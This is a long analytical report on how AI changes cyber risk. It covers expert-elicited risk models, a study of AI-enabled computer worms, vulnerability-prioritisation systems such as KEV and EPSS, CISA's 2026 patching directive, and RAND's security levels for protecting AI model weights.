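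The researchers approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Experts willing to spend weeks on such an exercise may differ from the rest, perhaps in how seriously they take the risk. With only nine people, one unusual view can also move the average a long way. At least two of the answers looked odd. One expert's value for a factor with AI was three times lower than the factor's baseline without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Some experts gave wide ranges when their best guess was far from everyone else's, as one would hope, while others seemed equally confident however far their guess was from the rest.

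SaferAI's experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Still, the quantities represent adoption and impact, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda said tests leave out. SaferAI included both in the formula, but had to estimate them from the judgements on which its experts agreed least.

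In the ransomware scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. When the researchers ran both sets of estimates through the whole model, the increase in total risk from AI was in places more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. Two quantities that are each 70% lower would produce a gap that large when multiplied together, because 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, or about an eleventh.

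SaferAI can't tell which group was closer to the truth, since nobody has measured the real values. It suspects that the simulated experts were too cautious. If so, the results for the eight scenarios that depend on simulated experts are too low, though a gap found in one scenario may not exist in the others.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm over the baseline. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, even though neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests email writing. The simulated experts justified this estimate by citing AI's ability to personalise messages and research victims. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had doubted that writing emails was what limited phishing, and a simulated expert's opinion does little to rebut the evidence from the FBI and Freenom.

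In espionage and in ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but SaferAI also identified a fault in the procedure: the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the average. For quantities, the model uses a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline damage ranges from $1 million to $100 million and is most likely $10 million. The mean is $23.5 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at $10 million but narrows the range to between $5 million and $20 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $10.8 million, even though nobody has claimed that AI makes the typical attack less damaging.

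The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and present the results as illustrations for others to criticise. They think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risk to address first. But the phishing and espionage results may be a reason to check what is behind a ranking before acting on it.

Every scenario assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, whether by evading safeguards or by altering an open-weight model, so the estimates don't cover well-protected commercial services. Every scenario also treats each step as either a success or a failure. For an attack that nobody carries out today, the baseline is zero, so the increase due to AI can't be expressed as a multiple.

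### One bottleneck: the computer worm

Halstead and Righetti (2026) took a narrower approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They studied only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large scale, but in depth. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017.

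They think one task, obtaining what they call an "elite exploit", holds back most people who might release such a worm. Such an exploit works without the victim clicking on anything, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million systems. Their best evidence is that in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya.

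History also suggests that many people would be willing to release worms. Individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, some to show off their skill, and largely stopped when better security made it too difficult. If lack of ability stops such people now, AI that supplied the ability could matter a great deal. However, two attacks are limited evidence for this conclusion, and the states behind them, North Korea and Russia, had considerable skills of their own. Security software has also improved since 2017, so a future worm might need more than an elite exploit to spread as far.

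Halstead and Righetti sorted attackers into five classes by the highest OC level they can reach. For each class, they multiplied the chance that it could launch a worm within a year by the chance that some member would be willing. They then calculated the chance that at least one class attacks. If one class has a 10% chance and another has 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. They multiplied the combined chance by the damage to get the expected harm from the first major attack. They stopped there because that attack could prompt either copycats or better defences, and they saw no good way to model what would follow.

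They compared a world in which AI stops improving with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits after three months of full-time work. Their survey put the number of such hackers at roughly 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. The scenario assumes an open-weight model without safeguards.

The researchers invited 33 people to a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, and paid participants an average of about $700. In July and August 2025, 21 people responded, 13 of them "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 8 of them cyber security experts. A second round in December and January had 17 respondents, only 4 of them experts. Participants received a 16-page briefing that left out the researchers' own estimates, but they could not discuss their answers with one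 another. The experts were people the researchers could easily recruit, and some had commented on drafts of the report.

Halstead and Righetti assume that a worm would cost between $1 billion and $150 billion. Their model combines this range with the participants' estimates of ability and willingness, and implies that the AI in the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Participants also estimated the overall risk directly. The baseline probabilities in the table are the medians with AI divided by the increases that Halstead and Righetti report.

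| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | AI supplies elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

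In every row, the estimated risk is three to five times as high with AI, but the estimates of absolute damage are inconsistent. From the baseline probabilities, Halstead and Righetti calculate expected yearly damage of about $2.4 billion for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. When the survey asked the same people about the damage from all worms, the experts' answer was about six times higher and the superforecasters' about ten times higher. That question includes smaller and repeated attacks, but Halstead and Righetti doubt that these could explain the gap, since the largest worms should do most of the damage. They call the higher baseline implausible. It is also far above the recorded damage since 2009, which averages roughly $1 billion a year.

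Very unlikely disasters may explain some of the difference. Experts in the survey estimated the probability of each range of losses, and these estimates were used to calculate expected damage. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to losses of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That adds $0.95 billion to expected yearly damage if such losses would be $1 trillion, and $9.5 billion if they would be $10 trillion. People have little feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%, but here it can change the estimate by billions of dollars.

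The damage from a single worm is almost as hard to estimate. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher triggered after about seven hours, when infections were doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti calculated that damage would have reached $3.9 trillion, nearly 5% of the world's yearly output at the time, if the worm could infect every computer running the older versions of Windows, the doubling had continued for another 13 hours, and damage had risen in proportion to infections. They rejected this figure because victims would have disconnected their machines, the worm would have run short of new targets, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They preferred scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Their judgement seems sensible, but it lowered the worst case by a factor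 of at least 20, more than the whole effect that the survey attributed to AI.

The survey also predates Claude Mythos Preview. Participants expected AI to reach the level in the scenario around 2030, though the experts' median was a couple of years later than the superforecasters'. At the time, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had built an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that had every feature of an elite exploit except reach, because too few computers run FreeBSD.

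These are Anthropic's own results, achieved by expert teams with large computing budgets, whereas the scenario concerns lone hackers of moderate skill. Halstead and Righetti still can't rule out that an open-weight Mythos-level model without safeguards would meet their definition, and they now think the forecast dates look too late. The estimate of how much such AI would increase the risk doesn't depend on those dates, because it assumes the ability has arrived. Mythos therefore makes the estimate more relevant but no more accurate.

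### Is a bad number better than none?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a risk model predicts ten times more damage and yearly losses don't change, its makers have to explain why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is almost impossible to disprove. They point to aviation, where US rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators can enforce such a limit partly because aircraft fly so many hours and crashes are hard to hide. Large worms are too rare for this kind of check. A year without one is 88% likely if the yearly risk is 12%, and 59% likely if the risk is 41%, so a single such year is weak evidence about which forecast was better.

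A more immediate benefit of numerical estimates is that they reveal disagreement. In the worm study, the authors, the experts and the superforecasters mostly came within a factor of ten of one another on the overall risk. Their separate estimates showed that they disagreed about where the risk comes from, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. If each group had written only that the risk was "serious", they would have appeared to agree completely, and nobody would have known what to investigate next.

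Readers may remember an estimate and forget its range. Halstead and Righetti admit that people tend to give numerical estimates too much weight. The experts' baseline of $2.4 billion has a 90% interval from $470 million to $12 billion. If a regulator set a limit of $1 billion in expected yearly damage, it could not tell from this estimate whether the risk was above or below the limit. The interval also reflects only participants' uncertainty within the model, so it would not widen if the model had left something out.

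A more detailed model isn't necessarily better. Halstead and Righetti kept their model to three parameters because simple models often forecast as well as complex ones when data are scarce, and because each additional estimate is another chance to make an error or a convenient choice. SaferAI's more detailed models can show which step of an attack AI helps most, but they required thousands of estimates, and SaferAI ended up taking most of them from an AI model.

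### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is safe only when each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step against the half of companies that are careless, and a 10% chance against the rest. The average chance at each step is 50%, so a four-step attack would seem to succeed about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The true figure is about 33%, because an attacker who gets through the first step has probably found a careless company and will probably get through the rest.

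SaferAI's method allows for this by asking for the chance of each step given that the attacker has completed the one before. In the example, the right answers are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, and multiplying them gives the correct result. But this works only if the experts assume the earlier step succeeded, and one who answers from general experience will tend to give the lower figures. The experts also had to mentally combine repeated uses of the same tactic, such as several moves from machine to machine, into one probability. SaferAI worries that this made the task harder and the answers worse.

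The worm model has a similar weakness, since it combines the classes of attacker as if their decisions were unrelated. A war could make several states and their sympathisers willing to attack at once. If two classes have a 10% and a 20% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one attacks could be anywhere from 20%, if the first attacks only when the second does, to 30%, if they never attack in the same year. This error is small compared with the disagreement about damage. The error from multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack can be much larger, and it grows with every step.

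### Defenders who adapt

SaferAI's models hold defences fixed while attackers improve. Its researchers justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for a few months, but it becomes less believable the further ahead a forecast looks.

Halstead and Righetti discuss defence but leave it out of their formula. AI helps both sides find flaws, attackers write exploits and software makers write patches, but it does less to get users to install those patches. They think 90% of users of widely used software plausibly install a patch within two weeks to three months of its release, so they expect more capable AI to increase the risk before patches are installed. The balance could shift after six to twelve months, as companies begin to release new software they have already checked with AI, but Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-term effect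 uncertain.

The worms of the early 2000s show how much defenders can change the trend in attacks by responding. In 2003, after a run of major attacks, Microsoft began issuing repairs on a regular schedule and introduced a filter to block unwanted email. Most worms at the time spread by email. The next year it changed the default settings of Windows XP so that far more computers received updates, and the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. An analyst in 2003 who multiplied attackers, attempts, success rate and damage, and assumed defences would stay the same, would have forecast many more worms than came.

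## How does knowing what attackers exploit change defence?

Microsoft's changes of 2003 and 2004 protected people against worms that nobody had written yet. Most defenders have the narrower task of deciding which known vulnerabilities in their own systems to fix first. Researchers and software makers publish tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year, each with an identifier in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A company can't fix all the ones in its systems at once, partly because a patch can break other software and staff have to test it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which on average fixed only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month.

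### Why most known flaws are never seen exploited

Jacobs and colleagues compared 192,035 published vulnerabilities with records from attack sensors around the world. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of the vulnerabilities, or 6.4%.

Attackers have good reasons to ignore the other flaws. Writing an exploit takes time, and someone who already has a working exploit for a popular program gains little from a second. Many flaws are in software that few people run, or help only an attacker who already has an account on the machine. The sensors also miss some attacks, because most of them recognise only the attacks they are programmed to look for, so a flaw may have been exploited without anyone detecting it.

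Defenders have traditionally ranked flaws by severity, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker would reach it, how complex the attack is, and how much damage it could do. The widely published version of the score doesn't change when an exploit appears.

Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw gives defenders information that its severity score leaves out. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper for the standards body NIST, Mell and Spring (2025) point out that a past attack shows the flaw is useful to attackers, can be turned into a working exploit, and can be reached in a real network. A flaw in a database that accepts connections from only one other machine may have a severity score of 9 even though almost no one can reach it. Repeated use also suggests that an exploit is reliable, because attackers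 have less use for one that usually crashes the target, which attracts attention, and only occasionally gives them control.

Severity scores also rate flaws one at a time, while attackers combine them. One moderate flaw might let an outsider into an ordinary account, and another might give that account administrator rights. Neither looks urgent alone, but together they give the outsider control of the machine. Investigators who reconstruct a real intrusion can see which combinations attackers use.

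### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures help compare ways of choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the defender fixes. Efficiency is the share of the defender's fixes that deal with exploited flaws.

In an invented case, a company has 10,000 flaws, and attackers will exploit 500 of them.

| Plan | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
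|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix by severity | 5,000 | 400 | 80% | 8% |
| Fix by predicted exploitation | 1,000 | 350 | 70% | 35% |

Choosing flaws by severity is better than choosing at random, since 5,000 flaws picked at random would include about 250 of the exploited ones. It also has the higher coverage, so a company that could fix 5,000 flaws immediately might reasonably prefer it. But a company that fixes 15.5% of its flaws in a month can fix only 1,550. If it works through the severity list in no particular order, it will fix about 124 exploited flaws in the first month. With the prediction list, it would fix all 350 exploited flaws on the list and have time for another 550 fixes.

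Both measures treat every flaw as equally important. A company that fixes 499 of the 500 exploited flaws has almost perfect coverage, but the unfixed flaw could be on the server that holds its customer records.

### The catalogue of known exploited flaws

The simplest way to use evidence of exploitation is to list the flaws attackers are exploiting. *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), created such a list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA adds a flaw when it has "reliable evidence" that attackers are using it against real organisations. According to Mell and Spring, the flaw must also have a CVE identifier, matter to US government or critical infrastructure systems, and have a fix or workaround.

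The catalogue began with 290 entries, based on figures in CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. It had 1,228 in December 2024, about 0.5% of all published flaws, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* gives a total of 1,814 in December 2026. A list that short is practical to work through, and it is simple to use because a flaw is either on it or not.

The main weakness of CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is that it can list a flaw only after someone has been attacked, noticed, and produced convincing evidence, so it protects only later targets. It also leaves out flaws that have no remedy and flaws in products CISA considers out of scope. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is safe.

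### Predicting the next month's attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every published flaw a daily probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit it within the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues describe the third version, which uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the vendor, the type of error, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone has published exploit code. A machine-learning program builds a series of decision trees from past data, with each tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

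They trained the system on data up to the end of October 2022, had it score every flaw as of 1 December, and then checked which flaws the sensors detected attacks on over the next 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Share of all flaws fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9.7 or higher | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| Listed in KEV | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Included in Metasploit, a public attack toolkit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
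| EPSS probability of 36% or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

The probabilities themselves were also good. A Brier score averages the squared difference between each forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect. EPSS scored 0.016, while giving every flaw the average chance of about 4% would have scored about 0.04.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to KEV. The test counts any recorded attempt, even one that failed or hit a machine without the flaw, while CISA wants evidence of attacks on real organisations. KEV's coverage of 5.9% therefore doesn't mean it missed 94% of successful attacks. EPSS was also predicting the same kind of sensor data it had learned from. Those sensors mostly monitored internet-facing equipment, so they were less likely to detect attacks on industrial systems or medical devices. They also couldn't distinguish a criminal's attempt from a researcher's.

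The fourth version of EPSS, released in 2025, added detections of malware and of attacks on individual computers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, by the system's developers, reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher covers 74.6% of the exploited ones, but only about 6% of the flaws fixed are exploited. Using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix achieves similar coverage, and 47% of the flaws fixed are exploited.

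An independent test was less favourable to EPSS. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws and found that they seldom agreed. Of the flaws that CISA later added to KEV, fewer than 20% had scored above 50% on EPSS at any point beforehand. The researchers concluded that EPSS rarely predicted exploitation.

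But accurate probabilities could also produce that result. Suppose 100 flaws each have a 60% chance of exploitation and another 9,900 each have a 3% chance. Attackers would exploit about 60 of the first group and 297 of the second, so only 17% of the exploited flaws would have scores above 50%, even though every score was correct. A cut-off of 50% is also much stricter than the one in the developers' test. EPSS can't score a zero-day until someone publishes it, so defenders get no warning from it about a Microsoft flaw that attackers find first. The finding is still a good reason not to treat a low score as a sign of safety.

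### Estimating the attacks nobody listed

Mell and Spring proposed a third measure in 2025, which estimates the chance that someone has already observed attackers exploiting a flaw. Its inputs are the flaw's old EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since its first. If those scores are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the estimate, called LEV (for "likely exploited vulnerabilities"), is

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

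with the last score reduced if its period is shorter than 30 days. This is the same arithmetic as for repeated attempts to steal a model's weights. In one of their examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had a monthly score above 16%, but after 20 periods its LEV was 70%.

The main use of LEV is to check lists such as KEV. Adding up the probabilities for all relevant flaws gives the number that a complete list should contain, and flaws with very high probabilities are good candidates for investigation. Several hundred flaws had a probability of almost 1, and many of them were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring tested. LEV can't replace those lists, because even with a threshold of only 10%, it picked out less than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue.

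Nobody has measured LEV's accuracy, and Mell and Spring call its margin of error "currently unknown". They treat LEV as a lower bound because EPSS makes little use of a flaw's history and so underrates flaws that attackers have already exploited. But the same weakness could also make LEV too high. EPSS gives similar scores to flaws that look alike. If those scores are right on average but too low for flaws with a history of attacks, they must be too high for flaws without one. LEV would then be too high, because its formula needs the chance of a first attack.

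In an extreme case, 100 similar flaws each have a score of 5% every month, and attackers exploit the same five each month. After 20 months they have still exploited only five, but LEV gives each of the 100 a 64% probability of having been exploited. Real attacks also repeat a great deal. The sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 different flaws in December 2022, compared with 12,243 over the full six and a half years.

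LEV implies that, as of January 2025, observers had seen attackers exploit 14.6% of all 273,979 flaws. That is more than twice the share that Jacobs and colleagues had counted two years earlier. Mell and Spring warn that the estimates for older flaws are less reliable, and they list a false assumption of independence as one possible source of error. For flaws published since March 2023, the estimate is only 1.5%.

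### When a fix tells attackers where to look

Defenders usually learn about a flaw at the same time as everyone else, when the software maker publishes a patch. Attackers can compare the program before and after the patch to see what changed, then attack people who haven't installed it. Publishing a patch can therefore harm people who are slow to install it, even though it helps those who install it quickly. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because attackers may find it on their own while users have no reason to act.

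Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, is an example from AI software. Older versions had a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The developers fixed it in version 1.3.0, released around the start of April 2025. The security firm Horizon3.ai published an analysis about a week later, and CISA added the flaw to KEV on 5 May. In June, Trend Micro, another security firm, reported that attackers were using the flaw to take over servers for a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. An AI model's safeguards would not have helped, because the flaw was in the ordinary software around the model.

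The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation seems to have shrunk greatly. *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026) cites figures from the security company Checkmarx that put the median at 840 days in 2018 and under two days now. These are a vendor's figures, reported second-hand, and such comparisons can easily exaggerate the change. A flaw published in January 2026 can't be first exploited 840 days later until 2028, so most exploited flaws in any recent sample will be ones that attackers used quickly. Unless the calculation corrects for this, the median will fall even if attackers are no faster.

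Attackers also continue to exploit old flaws. Mell and Spring cite a finding that 66% of exploits target vulnerabilities at least five years old. A company that quickly installs new patches but never installs older ones it missed is still exposed to many ordinary attacks.

The figures on patching give a clearer reason for concern. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in KEV during 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, from what Heaton gives as 32 days. Heaton adds that about 31% of breaches in the Verizon report began with an exploited vulnerability, more than began with stolen passwords.

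### Three days to fix the worst flaws

CISA responded on 10 June 2026 with a new directive, BOD 26-04, which replaced the one that had created KEV. In its notice, CISA (2026) said that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. KEV status is now one of four factors that set a federal agency's deadline for fixing a flaw. The others are whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them.

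Agencies have three days to deal with the most urgent flaws. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) says these are flaws that meet at least three of the four factors, while CyberScoop's example meets all four. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Agencies don't always have to install a patch. They can also disable the software or take it off the internet, according to Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026).

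Agencies can postpone less important fixes to make room for urgent ones. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of vulnerabilities needed attention within three days and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline today. Agencies have 180 days from the directive to begin meeting the new timelines. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory for its providers by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

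Even a three-day deadline may be too slow for some flaws. If attackers exploit half of the flaws they use within two days of disclosure, an agency can meet the deadline and still have an intruder in its systems. The directive therefore requires agencies to check the most urgent cases for signs of a break-in. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, CISA requires this because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already there.

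The directive concentrates on the edge of the network because, according to CISA, intruders already inside mostly rely on valid passwords and badly configured systems rather than flaws in products (Help Net Security, *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, 2026). Faster patching does little to stop these intruders, so organisations also need to change the design of their networks.

### Designing attacks out

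Google made such a change after the intrusion called Operation Aurora. In January 2010, the company announced that attackers in China had broken into its network the month before and stolen intellectual property. The attackers had used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, so Google could not have learned of the flaw from a catalogue of published flaws or a prediction based on them. Patching the browser would also have left a larger problem in place. Like most companies at the time, Google trusted connections from inside its own network, so attackers who compromised one office computer could use it to reach much else.

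Over the following years, Google built BeyondCorp, a system that gives no special trust to the office network. It checks the user and the device before granting access to an application, whether the request comes from headquarters or a café. An attacker who takes over an employee's computer can still misuse whatever that employee is allowed to reach, but no longer benefits from being on the office network. Google had learned from the intrusion what attackers could do after getting in, and that lesson applied equally to flaws that nobody had found.

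Evidence about exploited flaws has also influenced the choice of programming languages. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. C and C++ largely rely on programmers to avoid these errors, while memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. It achieved this reduction mainly by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone. Most of the memory errors had been in recently written code, because developers find and fix flaws in older code over time.

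AI could speed up this change by translating old programs into safer languages. Meserole (2026) mentions this idea in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to the US Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum. But translation could introduce new mistakes, and a memory-safe language doesn't prevent every kind of flaw. For example, Langflow is written mostly in Python, which is memory-safe, but its server still ran code from people who hadn't logged in.

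### Will past attacks predict AI-written ones?

EPSS is trained on attacks from a time when writing an exploit was usually slow and expensive. If AI makes exploits cheap to write, attackers may start using flaws that were never worth the effort before, and EPSS gives those flaws low scores because of its training data.

The earlier invented case shows how a defender might fail to notice that its predictions are missing more of the flaws attackers exploit. The company fixes the 1,000 flaws most likely to be exploited, of which attackers use 350. Attackers also exploit 150 of the other 9,000, or about 1.7%. Suppose exploits become easier to develop and that rate rises to 5%, or 450 flaws, while nothing else changes. Coverage falls from 70% to 44%, but efficiency stays at 35%. A company that tracks only efficiency will conclude that its predictions are as good as before.

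Some of the signals EPSS uses could also become less useful for predicting exploitation. Published exploit code used to be evidence that a skilled person had thought a flaw worth the time. If AI tools produce such code for thousands of flaws, it will be weaker evidence of what attackers intend to do. If attackers generate exploits privately instead, the absence of published code will be less reassuring.

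The change may be slower, because attackers who can still break in through five-year-old flaws don't need many new ones, and cheap exploits don't help them find buyers for stolen data. EPSS also updates its scores daily, and its developers periodically retrain it. They said in 2025 that the third version's accuracy had declined only slightly over two years, though that was before AI models became good at writing exploits.

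More recent figures are hard to interpret. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that on 4 May 2026 the fourth version scored 0.514 on a measure that summarises coverage and efficiency across all possible cut-offs. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.025. The fifth version, released in June, scored 0.633 on the same data. Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.78 for the third version in December 2022, apparently using the same measure. The lower recent scores might mean that attacks have become harder to predict, but the developers have also broadened the range of attacks they count, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Testing each version on both old and new attacks, with the same sensors, would help separate the two explanations.

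Only one of the four factors in CISA's directive, KEV status, depends on what attackers have already done. The other three (exposure to the internet, ease of automation and the control an exploit gives) are properties of the flaw and of the machine it is on, so they should remain useful even if attackers change their habits. When a machine is exposed, defenders would be sensible to give these three factors more weight than a low EPSS score.

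### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

AI also finds flaws for defenders. Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tests AI models' hacking abilities, discussed with ChinaTalk why AI has so far favoured defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws in bulk and to monitor networks. Software makers have an advantage because they have the source code, can search it before release, and need no exploit to justify a repair. Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software by August 2025. Meserole adds that AI can write and test patches, help decide which to install first, and sort through security alerts. Some developers, such as Anthropic with Project Glasswing, have given defenders early or special access to their best models.

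Neither witness is neutral, since Saxe co-founded a security company and AI developers fund Meserole's organisation. Defenders also announce the flaws they find, while attackers keep theirs secret, so a comparison based on public successes will tend to make defence look stronger than it is.

The opposing argument is that finding flaws was never the main difficulty. Organisations already fail to fully fix most of the vulnerabilities in KEV, which are the ones they have the strongest reason to fix. If AI doubles the number of known flaws, it also doubles the number of patches that staff must test and install, and each patch gives attackers information about the flaw it fixes.

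Suppose a company learns of 100 new flaws a month and fixes 15.5% of its open flaws each month. Its backlog settles at about 645, when it fixes 100 a month. If the number of new flaws doubles and the company still fixes 15.5%, the backlog settles at about 1,290, but its staff must fix 200 a month. If they can fix only 100, the backlog keeps growing by 100 a month.

Which argument is right probably depends on who installs the patches. The maker of a web browser or cloud service can use AI to find a flaw, repair it, and update most users within days, often automatically, so faster discovery mainly helps defenders. A small water company with old equipment and no security staff may wait months to install a similar fix, or never get one because the manufacturer has closed. AI's discoveries could give attackers more published weaknesses to use against that company, unless AI also makes patches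 cheaper to test and install.

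## How strong must an AI developer's own defences be?

AI developers have far more money and security staff than a small water company, but skilled attackers also have more reason to target them. Patching is only part of the defence they need. RAND's 2024 study of model weights defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of its ranks of attacker (OC1 to OC5). Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

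### The five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of its measures | Security staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access limits and logs for the weights; two-step login; software updates within two weeks | May be one person |
| SL2 | Lone professionals; capable groups making little effort | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys for login; outside testers | Qualified people on call at all hours |
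| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; background checks; two independent layers of defence | Two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is more |
| SL4 | Most standard state operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no phones near the weights; vetting of investors; four independent layers | About 100 or more, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state attackers |
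| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network cut off from the outside world, or inside special tamper-proof hardware; armed guards; nobody works alone; eight independent layers | Adds a team that searches for zero-days |

A layer of defence counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. RAND is less confident about its top security level, SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

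The staff numbers are a rough guide to cost, and a poor one for large companies. Under the 5% rule for SL3, a company with 2,000 employees would need 100 security staff, the same number RAND gives for SL4. Much of the cost of the higher levels comes from slower work. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, and the company runs only software that has passed a strict review. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail that review because they rely on so much outside code, so the developer would have to secure them at great expense or build its own.

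Security measures such as the SL4 limit on outgoing data can interfere with a developer's business. RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected site in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights, which is 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. If a token of text takes about four bytes, the site could send out about 34 million tokens a day. That is enough for 34,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, so a popular service would need many such sites.

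The limit may still be too loose. RAND warns that a thief might keep only 4 bits of each weight, and that a quarter of a model might be enough to be dangerous. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief who did both would need only a sixteenth of the file, or 62.5 gigabytes, which could leave the site in 15 months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

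### How a score becomes a requirement

RAND generally places a measure at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 (more than a 20% chance of success) on the route it blocks. In an "organisational leverage" attack, for example, an adversary gains financial or legal power over the company. An investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access to the company's systems. RAND scores this route 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. OC4 is the lowest category that scores above 1, so the defence belongs at SL4, where RAND lists the vetting of investors. RAND doesn't state which score led to which measure, but vetting investors clearly addresses this route.

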